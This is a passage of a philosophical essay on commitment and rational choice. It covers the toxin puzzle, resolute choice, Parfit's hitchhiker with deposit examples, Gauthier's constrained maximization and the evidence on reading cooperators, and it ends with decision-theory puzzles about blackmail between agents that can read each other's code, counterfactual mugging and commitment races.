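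This is a good argument for making up her mind, if she can, but a weaker one for drinking, because the woman on the couch has no decision to make at eight in the morning. Gauthier imagines an objector who accepts that forming the intention is rational but still calls drinking irrational. Gauthier admits that this position is formally consistent, but objects that it leaves a rational person trying to outwit her own rationality. He thinks we should prefer an account that doesn't. That is a reason to hope he is right, but it won't persuade someone who already thinks that rationality can sometimes be a handicap.

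If Gauthier is right, resolve is a third kind of commitment. It starts with a decision at a particular time, as a deposit starts with a payment. Unlike a deposit, it changes only what the player has most reason to do, not her options or their consequences.

Suppose the donor is equally sure that the woman on the couch and a resolute player will drink. Both drink and get $1,000,000. The resolute player has slept better, and at eight o'clock she could still walk away and avoid the illness, which the woman on the couch can't do. The donor has the same information about both, so that information can't explain these differences.

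Gauthier's kind of resolve also fails in some cases where a contract would work. Suppose two farmers, Anna and Ben, could help each other with the harvest. Anna's crops ripen first, so Ben would have to help her before she helped him. Working alone, Anna gets 5 points and Ben gets 9. If they help each other, Ben gets 10, and Anna has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting 0. If Anna takes Ben's help without returning it, she gets 10 and he gets 0.

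Anna would average 6.4 points by promising to return the help and always doing so. But on Gauthier's account, it isn't rational to keep a commitment once keeping it would leave her worse off than if she had never made it. Ben can work out that she would help him only if she was lucky. He expects 0.8 × 10 = 8 points from helping her, so he works alone. A contract under which Anna forfeited more than 10 points for breaking her word would solve the problem. Gauthier's own solution is to commit to general policies, since a person can be better off for having a policy even if following it on a given day makes them worse off. That helps people who make many such promises, but someone who makes only one may still need the contract.

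### Resolute choice, and what the player would regret

Edward McClennen, whose *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* appeared in 1990, also thinks a rational player drinks. Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) describes McClennen's resolute chooser as someone who commits to the plan that looks best at the start and sticks to it whether or not it still looks best later. Someone who followed Strotz's strategy of consistent planning would never get the $1,000,000, because they would foresee that they wouldn't drink.

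Unlike a captain who is tied to the mast or one who isn't tempted by the song, a resolute Ulysses would hear the song, want to turn the ship, be able to turn it, and sail on. According to Verbeek (2007), Jon Elster doubts that such a captain is possible. Elster holds that a person prefers one thing to another if and only if they choose it when offered both. Nobody can then choose against their own preferences, so a captain who sails on must have preferred to. This definition rules out resolve as a separate kind of commitment, but it also makes it impossible to describe the struggle that most people would say the captain had won.

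McClennen needs to explain why the later self should go along with the earlier one. Piper reports in *McClennen on Resolute Choice* that the person must be able to defend the plan both when making it and when carrying it out. The defence is that planning saves scarce resources that the person values at both times. This works well for someone who would otherwise have to keep spending resources on binding devices. It is less convincing in the toxin puzzle, because by the afternoon the player already has the money and drinking the toxin would only make her ill.

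Piper also says that resolute choice requires reason rather than will or commitment in the ordinary sense. The person has to remember how they ranked the options and keep that ranking consistent over time. If so, the resolute captain is more like the untempted one than the one tied to the mast. He sails on because he still ranks the plan above the passing desire to turn.

In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou (2022) notes that if rational people can simply stick to their resolutions, paying for binding devices that remove or penalise the alternatives may be needlessly roundabout, and only irrationally irresolute people would need them. This applies to problems of self-control. In dealings with others, a resolute person might still need a deposit if nobody could see how resolute they were.

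Michael Bratman agrees that plans can give people reasons to resist what they currently prefer, but denies that a plan to drink the toxin does so once the prize is settled. In Bratman (1999), *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Ann likes beer with dinner and a book afterwards, but can't concentrate on the book if she has more than one beer. She plans to have one, but after drinking it she briefly prefers a second beer to the book. Bratman asks how she will see her choice when the plan is over. By the end of the evening she would regret having drunk the second beer, and would not regret having refused it, so she should stick to the plan.

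The same test gives a different result for the toxin player. If she drinks, she will spend the evening ill and wish she hadn't, because the money was hers anyway. If she doesn't drink, she will regret nothing. A player who accepts Bratman's test can foresee this at midnight, so she still cannot form the intention. On this view, resolve is a real kind of commitment but a less powerful one than binding. It can keep Ann to one beer, but the toxin player would need a binding device like the forbidden hitman to get her money.

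I find Bratman's position the most plausible of the three because it explains why sticking to a resolution usually seems sensible while drinking the toxin seems mad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no wide agreement that a rational player would drink, and those who find the idea absurd treat that as an objection to Gauthier's and McClennen's views.

### Refusing to reconsider

Spohn thinks that even a follower of CDT should drink. In his version the prize is $10,000 and the player drinks at noon. If she decides only when she is standing in front of the glass, it is too late to affect the scanner, and she should decide not to drink. If she decides before midnight, her decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, as in his model of Newcomb's problem. Deciding to drink then wins her $10,000 and makes her sick for a few hours, so CDT recommends it. At noon she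 drinks without further thought. The offer itself requires an early decision here, so Spohn doesn't have to suppose that she made it before she heard of the game.

Spohn still needs the player to have ruled out reconsidering, because if she reconsidered at noon, she would find no reason to drink. Kavka's rules stop her from arranging to forget the facts, but they seem to allow her to remember the facts and decline to think about them, as Spohn's player does, if she can do that.

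Richard Holton proposed a similar account of resolutions, such as those people make at New Year. Someone who resolves to give up smoking has two intentions, to stop smoking and not to let that intention be deflected. The second intention protects the first by keeping the smoker from reconsidering whether to stop. As Bruxvoort (2023) explains in *Resolution and Resolve*, the second intention gives the smoker no new reason to stop. So an intention of this kind can't give the toxin player the reason to drink that Kavka says she lacks.

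Liberman doubts that an intention not to reconsider can protect even the smoker. Whatever makes a cigarette tempting also makes it tempting to reconsider the decision to quit, and then to drop the intention not to reconsider. She suggests replacing that intention with a desire not to reconsider, which can draw on the wish to be someone who carries out their plans. Bruxvoort replies that temptation can overwhelm this desire just as easily, and that the most rational defence is to become a person who isn't tempted. The toxin player is worse off than the smoker, because the player has a good reason not to drink the toxin, while temptation makes the smoker's reasons for smoking look better than they are.

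Of these kinds of resolve, Spohn's is the closest to formal pre-commitment. The decision happens at a particular time, helps cause the later act, and can be read by anyone with a scanner. But it lacks the outside process that Elster required in 1979, and it works only while the player refuses to reconsider. If she had signed an agreement to give everything she owned to a political party she disliked unless she drank the toxin, she would still drink it however often she reconsidered.

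### Deciding and predicting

People often commit themselves when they can't predict that they will succeed. This counts against the reply, which a defender of the predictability claim might give, that a resolution is just a way of making oneself predictable. *A crisis of commitment* (Marušić, 2015) discusses decisions to quit smoking and promises of lifelong fidelity. People who make these commitments usually know that many others have failed, and have rarely gathered any evidence that they will do better. It can seem to follow that they have no right to make the commitment.

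Marušić thinks this is a mistake, because a prediction about what will happen should rest on evidence, while a commitment to do something should rest on reasons that make the action worthwhile. Suppose that four out of five people who try to quit smoking relapse, and that a smoker knows of nothing that sets her apart from them. She can't reasonably predict that she will succeed, but her health is still a good reason to quit, and she can rationally decide to do it.

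People can also predict what they will do without being committed to doing it. Suppose the toxin player learned that the billionaire's staff would slip the toxin into her lunch whatever she did. She would be certain she would swallow it, but the scanner would detect no intention to drink it. If commitments were a kind of prediction, her certainty should have been enough to count as one.

Marušić's argument doesn't help her win the money, because she lacks the kind of reason that the smoker has. But it suggests that her lack of a reason to drink is what stops her from intending to, rather than any certainty she has at midnight that she won't. That lack of a reason also explains why she can be so certain.

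Other philosophers give expectation a larger role. In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, Hinchman (2017) argues that committing oneself involves expecting that one's later self will be "swept along" by a story it is taking part in. This expectation differs from an outsider's forecast because forming the intention helps start the story.

An observer, however, may need only the prediction. Marušić mentions that a promise of fidelity may come with an invitation to have children and share a thirty-year mortgage. The person invited can accept that the promise is rational and sincere and still want to know how likely the promiser is to keep it. Similarly, if the toxin player is going to be ill tomorrow, her employer has to find cover whether she decided to drink the toxin or mistook it for water.

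This reply is right about most observers, but not about the billionaire, who pays for the intention itself. It doesn't show that a prediction is also enough for the agent. If a perfect predictor told the smoker's husband that she would quit, he could throw out the ashtrays that evening, but she would still have to turn down the next cigarette.

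## The stranded traveller, judged by character or by deposit

In the toxin puzzle, the billionaire pays for an intention, whether or not anyone drinks. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a traveller who must convince a stranger about a future act. His car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and he offers the only other driver for miles a great reward for a lift home. He has no money with him, so he can only promise to pay on arrival. He can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him than not paying, so he knows he would break his promise. The driver can tell, and the traveller spends the night in the desert.

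Parfit argues that the traveller cannot get home by simply deciding to keep the promise, because nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. The toxin player has the same difficulty. The traveller would have been better off if he had been trustworthy.

Decision theorists call this problem Parfit's hitchhiker. In LessWrong's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the traveller is dying of thirst, the price is $100 from a cash machine in town, and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist famous for reading faces. A follower of CDT would not pay in town, because the ride is already over, so Ekman drives off. A follower of EDT would not pay either, because in town they would already know they had survived, just as a player facing a full transparent box already knows the million is there. Ekman drives off again. A follower of FDT would pay. While talking to Ekman, they can work out what their own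 decision procedure will do in town, so they can truthfully promise the money.

### Three travellers

Suppose a lift is worth $1,000 to a traveller, the price is $100, and the trip costs the driver $60 in time and fuel. The driver will go only if payment seems more than 60 per cent likely. Ada keeps her promises, and the driver can see that she does. Boris keeps his too, but the driver can't tell, and thinks a stranger like him is as likely to cheat as to pay. Clara would happily keep the $100, but she has a ring that is worth $150 to her for sentimental reasons and nothing to anyone else, and she lets the driver hold it until she pays.

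| | Gets a lift? | Pays in town? | Traveller's gain | Driver's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada** | Yes | Yes | $900 | $40 |
| **Boris** | No | Would have paid | $0 | $0 |
| **Clara, with the ring** | Yes | Yes | $900 | $40 |
| **Clara, without the ring** | No | Would not have paid | $0 | $0 |

In town, Clara pays the $100 because she would otherwise lose her ring. If the driver had taken her without it, she would have left without paying. Boris could also get a lift by handing over a ring, but he would pay with or without a deposit. His deposit would only reassure the driver, while Clara's also changes whether she pays. The predictability claim is therefore right about Boris and wrong about Clara. A driver who holds the ring doesn't need to know which of them is in the car.

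Boris would keep his promise, but the driver can't tell that he would. Leaving a ring as a deposit solves this problem only if Boris has a ring. A traveller with nothing the driver could usefully hold has to rely on character.

### The determinist's reply

A determinist can say that Clara was always going to hand over the ring. On this view, she was effectively pre-committed to paying before she took it off her finger, and the deposit didn't divert her from cheating because she was never on course to cheat.

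This is correct, but the ring is still one of the causes of her payment, just as the cables still hold up the bridge in a deterministic world. Boris would have paid without leaving a deposit.

The case also shows that the driver needs to know what a traveller would do after a lift, whereas effective pre-commitment concerns what the traveller will do. If the driver leaves Boris in the desert, Boris never pays, so under determinism he was effectively pre-committed to not paying, although he is perfectly honest. The forecast "he won't pay me" comes true for everyone the driver leaves behind. If the driver had instead predicted that Boris would pay and given him a lift, that forecast would also have come true.

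If the driver reads faces perfectly, a traveller who would cheat never reaches town, so nobody ever stands at the cash machine intending to cheat that driver. LessWrong's entry on pre-commitment suggests that an agent might still commit itself to a response to the input that would represent this impossible situation. The driver's decision depends on that response.

To apply the test from the first section, suppose the driver is certain that both Ada and Clara will pay. Both get a lift and come out $900 ahead. The driver is equally confident in each, but for different reasons. If the ring slipped out of the driver's pocket and Clara found it on the seat, she would have no reason left to pay. If Ada lost her conscience on the way, nothing would hold her to her promise. Neither change would affect the other traveller's reasons for paying.

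Their reasons for paying may differ too. Paying leaves Clara $50 better off than refusing, so every decision theory recommends it. If cheating would bother Ada more than losing $100, paying is also best by her own values. The theories differ only over an Ada who cares solely about her own interests and pays anyway.

### Becoming trustworthy

Parfit thought that such an Ada acts irrationally, at least under the theory that each person should do what is best for themselves. Under the same theory, the traveller should make himself trustworthy if he can. Parfit saw no contradiction in this, and supported the point with a story about an armed robbery. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. Opening it probably wouldn't save them, because the family could identify the robber's car. The man takes a drug that causes brief madness, and is soon reeling about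 and inviting the robber to carry on. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best course is to flee. Parfit says it was rational for the man to take the drug, even though he acts irrationally under its influence.

On this view, acquiring an honest character is a kind of binding act, like taking the drug. It happens earlier, makes the later act likely, and can be worth doing even though it leads to acts that the theory condemns. But Gauthier defended those acts in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), much as he later defended drinking the toxin, by arguing that it is rational to act on a disposition that it is rational to have.

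Critics have asked Gauthier what this disposition could be. If it is a psychological mechanism that forces people to cooperate, it works like Ulysses' ropes, and cooperating is not a rational choice because it is hardly a choice. If it changes what people want, it works more like Clara's ring, and cooperating becomes what serves them best. Neither account describes the person Gauthier had in mind, who could profit by cheating and rationally chooses not to. His resolute toxin player faces the same challenge.

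### Agents who can be partly read

Parfit's traveller is transparent, but Gauthier called real people translucent, meaning that others can tell, with better than chance accuracy but not with certainty, whether they are disposed to cooperate. He asked how readable people must be for a cooperative disposition to benefit them. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) sets out his calculation.

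Two people meet in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets u₂ if both cooperate, u₁ if neither does, 1 for exploiting a cooperative partner, and 0 for cooperating with someone who defects. A "constrained maximizer" cooperates with people she takes to be like herself. A "straightforward maximizer" always does whatever gets him the most in the case at hand, which means defecting. A share r of the population are constrained maximizers. When two of them meet, with probability p they recognise each other and cooperate. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, with probability q she mistakes him for one of her own kind and he exploits her. In all other meetings nobody cooperates, and each person gets u₁.

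A constrained maximizer therefore expects

u₁ + rp(u₂ − u₁) − (1 − r)qu₁.

The second term is her gain from mutual cooperation, and the third is her loss to exploiters. A straightforward maximizer gains only from the constrained people he takes in, so he expects

u₁ + rq(1 − u₁).

The constrained disposition pays when the first sum is larger than the second. Cancelling u₁ and dividing by rq(u₂ − u₁) gives Gauthier's condition:

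p/q > (1 − u₁)/(u₂ − u₁) + (1 − r)u₁/[r(u₂ − u₁)].

The first term on the right reflects the temptation to exploit cooperators, and the second the danger of meeting exploiters. If u₂ = 2/3, u₁ = 1/3 and half the population are cooperators, the terms are 2 and 1, so p must be more than three times q. Cooperators who recognise each other 90 per cent of the time therefore do better than exploiters only if they misjudge exploiters less than 30 per cent of the time. If they misjudge them 20 per cent of the time, cooperators average 0.45 and exploiters 0.40. At 40 per cent, cooperators average 0.42 and exploiters 0.47.

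For these payoffs the condition simplifies to p/q > 1 + 1/r. The ratio p/q must exceed about 2.1 if nine people in ten are constrained, and 11 if only one in ten is. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, accordingly reads Gauthier as showing that the disposition is better only where people are readable enough and enough of them already have it. Gauthier accepted that a constrained maximizer would do badly among people who all cheat when it benefits them.

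The calculation also treats everyone else's disposition as fixed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that it arguably applies only to a single rational actor joining a population of people who simply follow rules. If everybody chose a disposition by Gauthier's formula, r would depend on their choices, so none of them could take it as given. With p/q at 3, a population that started at 60 per cent constrained would have reason to become wholly constrained, and one that started at 40 per cent would have reason to give up on cooperation. Rational people couldn't work out from the formula alone which of these to expect.

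*Translucent Players* (2014) offers a later model that doesn't rely on dispositions. A player who thinks of switching strategies believes that the other player will notice with probability α and respond. With the same payoffs and two people who both plan to cooperate, switching to defection yields 1 if the partner misses it and 1/3 if the partner notices and defects too, for an average of 1 − 2α/3. Sticking to the plan yields 2/3, so an entirely selfish player cooperates if the chance of detection is more than one half. This can't help Parfit's traveller, because detection protects the other party only while they can still respond, and he changes his mind, or reveals that he never meant to pay, only after the driver has done the driving.

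### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank suggested how people might have become readable. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), he argued that emotions such as guilt and anger work as commitment devices. In one of his examples, Smith wants to steal Jones's $200 briefcase, and taking Smith to court would cost Jones $300 in lost earnings. If Jones cared only about money, he would let the theft go, and Smith, knowing this, would steal the briefcase. But if Smith can see that Jones would be furious enough to go to court whatever it cost, he leaves the briefcase alone.

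Guilt can make promises credible, as anger can make threats credible. If cheating the driver would make Ada feel worse than losing $100, guilt deters her much as the ring deters Clara, and her blush lets other people see this. An emotional disposition can therefore be both binding and visible to others. But it lacks the earlier act that formal pre-commitment requires, since people don't decide to start blushing. Ada's honesty came from her genes and upbringing, so it commits her though she did nothing to bring that about.

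The obvious difficulty is that anyone who could look honest without being honest would get every lift and never pay. Frank answers that true emotional expressions are hard to fake. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) points out that this is not enough in the long run, because evolution would favour any mutation that let cheats produce the signal as easily as honest people do. The paper describes a possible alternative in which deceivers and sceptical observers keep improving against each other, leaving frequent cooperation and occasional exploitation. A ring held by the driver avoids the problem of faking, provided it is worth $150 to its owner.

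### How well people read each other

According to Leong, people ask for deposits and contracts because they read one another badly. Frank, Gilovich and Regan tested how well people read one another in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Ninety-nine students met in groups of three and talked for half an hour, knowing that each would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the others. They could promise to cooperate, but nothing enforced the promises. Two cooperators got $2 each and two defectors got $1 each. If one player defected against a cooperator, the defector got $3 and the cooperator got nothing. Each student also predicted what the other two would do.

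Of the choices, 74 per cent were cooperative. Students were right 81 per cent of the time when they predicted cooperation and 57 per cent of the time when they predicted defection. Random guesses would have been right 74 and 26 per cent of the time. The students clearly predicted better than chance, but 43 per cent of the choices they expected to be defections were cooperative.

Dividing these payoffs by three gives the 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 of the worked example, so we can compare the students with Gauthier's threshold. Their 198 predictions imply that they expected cooperation in 89 per cent of the cases where their partner cooperated and 60 per cent of the cases where their partner defected. Using these figures for p and q gives a ratio of about 1.5. This overstates the ratio, because p should be the chance that both cooperators recognise each other. Gauthier's condition requires a ratio of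 about 2.4 when 74 per cent of people cooperate, and 2 even if nearly everyone does. His argument therefore needs people to predict each other more accurately than these students did, since at this level of accuracy habitual cheats would earn more than his cooperators. The students may have cooperated for reasons unlike his, however, and friends may read each other better than strangers do.

The finding has held up, though not in every study. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar studies. In the first, 60 students made 168 predictions and did no better than chance. They then pooled their studies with the original and two earlier replications, for a total of 702 participants and 1,368 predictions, and confirmed that people can predict these choices better than chance after a short conversation.

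In those studies people knew about the game while they talked, so would-be cheats had a reason to act trustworthy. Manson and colleagues had 105 students who had never met chat in groups of three for ten minutes, and only then told them about a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from $0 to $9. The students cooperated in two-thirds of their choices, but they could not tell who would defect, either against them or against the third member of the group. People who watched a video of the conversation without knowing that a game would follow came closest to beating chance, but beat it reliably only when judging players of the opposite sex. Four gestures that an earlier study had linked to selfish play (crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the hands and touching the face) did not predict the players' choices.

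Perhaps, then, people are better at judging promises than character. Players can make several promises when they talk before an announced game, but they make none in small talk. But one of the replications that Sparks and colleagues reanalysed found accurate predictions even after excluding players who had openly said they would defect, and two studies with unannounced games found some accuracy.

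The same question arises on the British game show *Golden Balls*, with far more money at stake. At the end of the show, two contestants talk face to face and then secretly choose "split" or "steal". If both split, they share the jackpot. If only one steals, that person takes it all, and if both steal, neither gets anything. In *Split or Steal?* (2012), van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler studied 574 contestants playing for more than $20,000 on average. They found that 53 per cent split, and that contestants were no more likely to split with someone they had reason to think would split too. In *Malleable Lies* (2019), Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder found that contestants who hedged their promises or only implied them were less likely to split, perhaps because people who mean to steal prefer words they can later defend as true.

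Outsiders can detect a little of this. *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2012) showed people a similar television game and asked them how likely each player was to cooperate. The viewers' estimates averaged 7 percentage points higher for players who cooperated than for those who didn't. Viewers also rightly expected more cooperation from players who had volunteered a promise.

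This evidence supports Leong. We can roughly estimate how much it matters by supposing that the driver in the desert meets travellers who are as honest and as easy to read as the students in the 1993 study.

| What the driver relies on | Driver's average gain per traveller |
|---|---|
| **Nothing, taking everyone** | $14 |
| **Faces, read as well as the students read them** | $17 |
| **Perfect reading of what each would do** | $29 |
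| **A ring from every traveller** | $40 |

Reading faces adds only $3, because the driver still carries some cheats and now leaves some honest people behind. A perfect reader avoids both mistakes. Deposits add more than $10 beyond what perfect reading adds. This extra gain, which Leong's explanation doesn't cover, comes from the quarter of travellers who would have cheated. A perfect reader can only leave them in the desert, but a driver who takes deposits can carry them home and collect the fare.

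### Smokers who put up a deposit

Clara is fictional, and a sceptic may doubt that deposits change what real people do. Those who put down deposits might be the ones who would have kept their word anyway. Researchers can test this by offering the deposit to people chosen at random, which avoids comparing self-selected depositors with everyone else. If deposits don't change behaviour, the people offered one will, as a group, keep their word no more often than those who weren't.

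Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) ran such a trial with smokers in the Philippines, reported in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*. They offered some of the smokers a savings account that paid no interest. Those who signed up deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got their money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed. Only 11 per cent of those offered the account signed up. Even so, smokers who were offered it, including those who declined, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the comparison group. If the offer had no effect on those who declined, signing up raised the chance of passing by about 27 percentage points.

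Unlike the traveller, who had to convince a driver, the smokers had nobody to convince. The bank's opinion of their willpower made no difference to whether they smoked. The deposit can't have worked by making them easier to predict, so it must have changed what some of them did. The difference persisted in surprise tests at twelve months, when the money was no longer at stake. Six months of being bound seems to have helped some smokers form a habit they could keep without the deposit.

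The trial counts only against the broader version of the predictability claim. The careful version is consistent with these results, since the smokers who quit because of the account acted differently from similar smokers in the comparison group.

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin found a similar result with savings accounts in another Philippine trial. They offered bank customers an account that blocked withdrawals until the customers reached a goal they had chosen. Twenty-eight per cent opened one, and after a year savings in the group offered the account had grown by about 80 per cent relative to the comparison group.

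Binding often fails, though. In a field experiment with low-income savers in the same country, 55 per cent of those who took up a savings contract with penalties defaulted and lost money. The problem was worst among people who knew they lacked self-control but underestimated how badly, and so chose contracts they couldn't keep. Clara would default too if her ring were worth only $70 to her. She would hand it over in the desert, perhaps sincerely, and then find at the cash machine that she preferred to keep the $100.

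## Blackmail between agents who know each other's source code

A blackmailer has to make a threat believable, often one he would rather not carry out. *The Blackmail Equation* (Armstrong 2010), a LessWrong post, describes such a case using a model that Eliezer Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop. Baron Chastity and the Countess of Rectitude have had an affair. He demands money and threatens to reveal the affair if she refuses, although this would hurt him as badly as her. His payoff comes first in each cell.

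| | Countess pays | Countess refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Baron reveals** | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| **Baron keeps silent** | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

Once the countess has paid or refused, the baron is 100 points better off keeping silent. If she expects him to decide at that point, she refuses and both get 0. To get any money, he has to settle his response in advance, and she has to know what it is. He has four possible tactics.

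| Baron's tactic | Countess's best reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Never reveal** | Refuse | 0, 0 |
| **Always reveal** | Refuse | −100, −100 |
| **Reveal only if she pays** | Refuse | 0, 0 |
| **Reveal only if she refuses** | Pay | 10, −10 |

In Armstrong's model, the two are programs that can read each other's code. Her program takes the baron's tactic as given and picks her best reply. His program runs hers four times, once for each tactic, and chooses the tactic that leaves him best off, which is blackmail. She pays, so he never has to reveal anything. It therefore doesn't matter how much carrying out the threat would hurt him, and Armstrong jokes that he could also threaten to burn down his own palace.

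Yudkowsky called the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". Two agents cannot both hold it over each other, because each would have to treat the other's choice as fixed even though that choice depended on its own. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same advantage over the player, who has to take the predictor's rule for filling the boxes as given.

If the baron can read in the countess's code that she will refuse whatever he does, blackmail would leave him with −100, so he keeps silent and both get 0. If each commits without knowing of the other's commitment, she refuses, he reveals the affair, and both lose 100. One commenter on Armstrong's post concluded that whoever pre-commits first wins. Another noted that revealing the secret would hurt both equally, so the countess could pay and then blackmail the baron to get her money back.

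A third objected that it is extremely hard to commit credibly to something you would clearly rather not do, and that the model assumes this difficulty away. Yudkowsky objected that the model shows only that a countess who reasons in a particular way is open to blackmail, and that she could refuse unconditionally. He thought the most likely solution was to respond to offers and ignore threats, but someone in the thread pointed out that nobody had an algorithm that did this reliably. The baron could describe his demand as an offer to keep quiet for 10 points. To call it a threat, the countess needs some view of what he would have done if he had not expected her to pay.

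### Whether commitment has a first moment

The remark about being the first to pre-commit started a long argument. One commenter replied that there is no "first" in pre-committing, because an agent's source code already commits it to certain actions. On this view, the agent can only carry out its code, not influence it. When people say they are making a pre-commitment, they are learning what their code will do or telling others about it. This is close to what Leong called effective pre-commitment eight years later.

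Another commenter answered that a program can influence its code by changing the text file, recompiling it and running the new version. The old code may have contained the instruction to do this, but it is no longer running.

A contributor called FAWS defended the ordinary idea of making a commitment with an example about timing. Someone may be considering a strategy they would abandon if the moment came, and five minutes later have committed to it and be ready to carry it out. The commenter who had denied that there was a "first" accepted this once they agreed on what it meant: the algorithm someone follows at ten o'clock and the one they follow at eleven are two different facts, and neither fact ever changes. Part of the dispute was therefore about words, and one participant thought both sides would predict the same behaviour in any given encounter.

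We can test what remains of the dispute by supposing that the countess's code pays blackmailers at ten o'clock but contains an instruction to replace itself at half past ten with code that refuses. If nothing interferes, it is already certain at ten that she will refuse at eleven, and there is no moment at which this becomes true. But if a power cut stops the replacement, she will still pay at eleven. The old code contains the instruction to make the edit, but the edit itself makes her refuse.

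A baron who reads her code at ten will expect her to pay if he checks only how it responds to a threat, but will expect her to refuse if he works out that it will edit itself at half past ten to refuse threats. In the second case he learns nothing new when the edit happens, but without the edit she would have paid him.

The commenters also disagreed about which version of the code matters to other people. One thought it was the original, and that an edited version was useful mainly as evidence about the original. The other pointed out that the baron could destroy every copy of the original.

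Suppose two barons threaten the countess, and she is certain that both will reveal the affair if she refuses. The first has always had code that makes him do this. The second rewrote himself because he calculated that she would pay. A countess who follows CDT treats them alike and pays both. But she might instead have code that makes her refuse anyone who became a blackmailer because it looked profitable. If the second baron had read that code beforehand, he would have had no reason to rewrite himself. The comment that began the discussion proposed a similar rule, under which she would give in only to agents who would blackmail even someone certain to refuse, and whom nobody deliberately made that way.

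The countess is equally sure of what both barons will do, so predictability can't explain why she treats them differently. Under this rule, she cares whether a baron's commitment depended on her expected response. But the rule doesn't help much if a baron misreads her code and rewrites himself anyway. She then loses 100 points by refusing him, when she would have lost 10 by giving in.

She may also be unable to tell the barons apart. If she pays everyone, every baron will threaten her, and she will lose 10 points each time. If she refuses everyone, the calculating barons will leave her alone, but she will lose 100 points for each of the others. Refusing everyone is therefore better only if fewer than one baron in ten would threaten her whatever her policy.

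### Counterfactual mugging

The commenter who denied that there was a "first" then raised a puzzle in which the agent has made no explicit decision in advance. In Nesov (2009), *Counterfactual Mugging*, a perfectly honest predictor, Omega, tells you that it tossed a fair coin and got tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You had not heard of the offer before the toss, and paying has no other consequences.

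People who would pay receive $10,000 on heads and lose $100 on tails, so they average 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. People who would refuse get nothing either way. Followers of updateless decision theory pay, because they follow the policy that looked best before they observed anything. According to LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging*, followers of CDT and EDT both refuse. A follower of EDT refuses for the same reason they take both boxes when the boxes are transparent.

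*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) separates two changes an agent must make to act as it would ideally have pre-committed to act. It must choose a decision rule instead of a single act, and it must stop taking its observations into account. Applying this to Omega's offer gives the following average gain from paying rather than refusing.

| | Taking tails into account | Ignoring the result |
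|---|---|---|
| **Choosing an act** | −$100 | −$50 |
| **Choosing a rule** | −$100 | +$4,950 |

Choosing a rule makes no difference to someone who takes it as settled that the coin came up tails, since the $10,000 is then out of reach. Someone who ignores the result but treats Omega's prediction as fixed still has no reason to pay, because paying then costs $100 half the time and brings in nothing. Soares and Fallenstein similarly found that an updateless version of CDT, which selects policies, gives the right answer in a blackmail problem. A countess who reasons this way decides how to respond to threats in general before she knows whether she will receive one.

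The obvious objection to paying is that the coin has already landed. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the two probabilities of 0.5 come from. They were reasonable before the toss, but someone who knows the coin landed tails gives tails a probability of 1 and is choosing between losing $100 and losing nothing. Defenders of paying have to explain why someone should act on odds they no longer believe. LessWrong reports that Nesov himself thought the slogan "Rationalists should win" could count against paying. Yudkowsky argued that most people would agree to pay if Omega made such offers regularly. That is probably true, but it changes the puzzle, because someone who expects more offers has an ordinary reason to pay now.

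In the blackmail thread, FAWS was asked whether it would matter if Omega had tossed the coin a thousand years ago. FAWS said it would not, because all that mattered was when they learned of the offer. FAWS had felt committed to paying as soon as they read the puzzle, because of earlier speculation about time travel. They thought that without that speculation they would have refused if pressed for a quick answer. Omega would therefore have been responding to a disposition FAWS had acquired without knowing about the offer.

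As with the honest traveller left in the desert, this disposition isn't quite effective pre-commitment. If the coin comes up heads, the player doesn't pay the $100, but receives $10,000 because they would have paid on tails.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a similar problem without a predictor. Alice receives a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob. Suppose Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows only low cards, she loses nothing when the card is low and $1 when it is high, because Bob will know that any card she hides is high. Her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half and she loses 25 cents each time.

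Hiding a low card costs her 25 cents compared with showing it, and the policy of hiding it benefits her only when her card is high. An updateless agent can keep the secret, but *Embedded Agency* notes that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. A real agent has to decide how long to think before it settles on a policy, and other agents may make commitments in the meantime.

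### Commitment races

One reader of Armstrong's post expected the baron and the countess to end up in a "precommitment arms race". She could commit to publishing the whole story herself if he threatened her. He could then commit to blackmailing her no matter what, and so on until one gave way or both were miserable.

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this could happen to any agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such agents threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they usually give in to credible threats themselves. Each therefore wants to commit before the others do. They would all benefit from learning more about the world and each other first, but each gains by committing early.

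Suppose the countess must decide whether to commit to refusing before she looks at what the baron is doing. If she looks first, he will have time to commit and she will end up paying 10. If she commits without looking, she loses 100 if he has already committed and nothing otherwise. She should therefore commit without looking if she thinks the chance that he has already committed is below 10 per cent.

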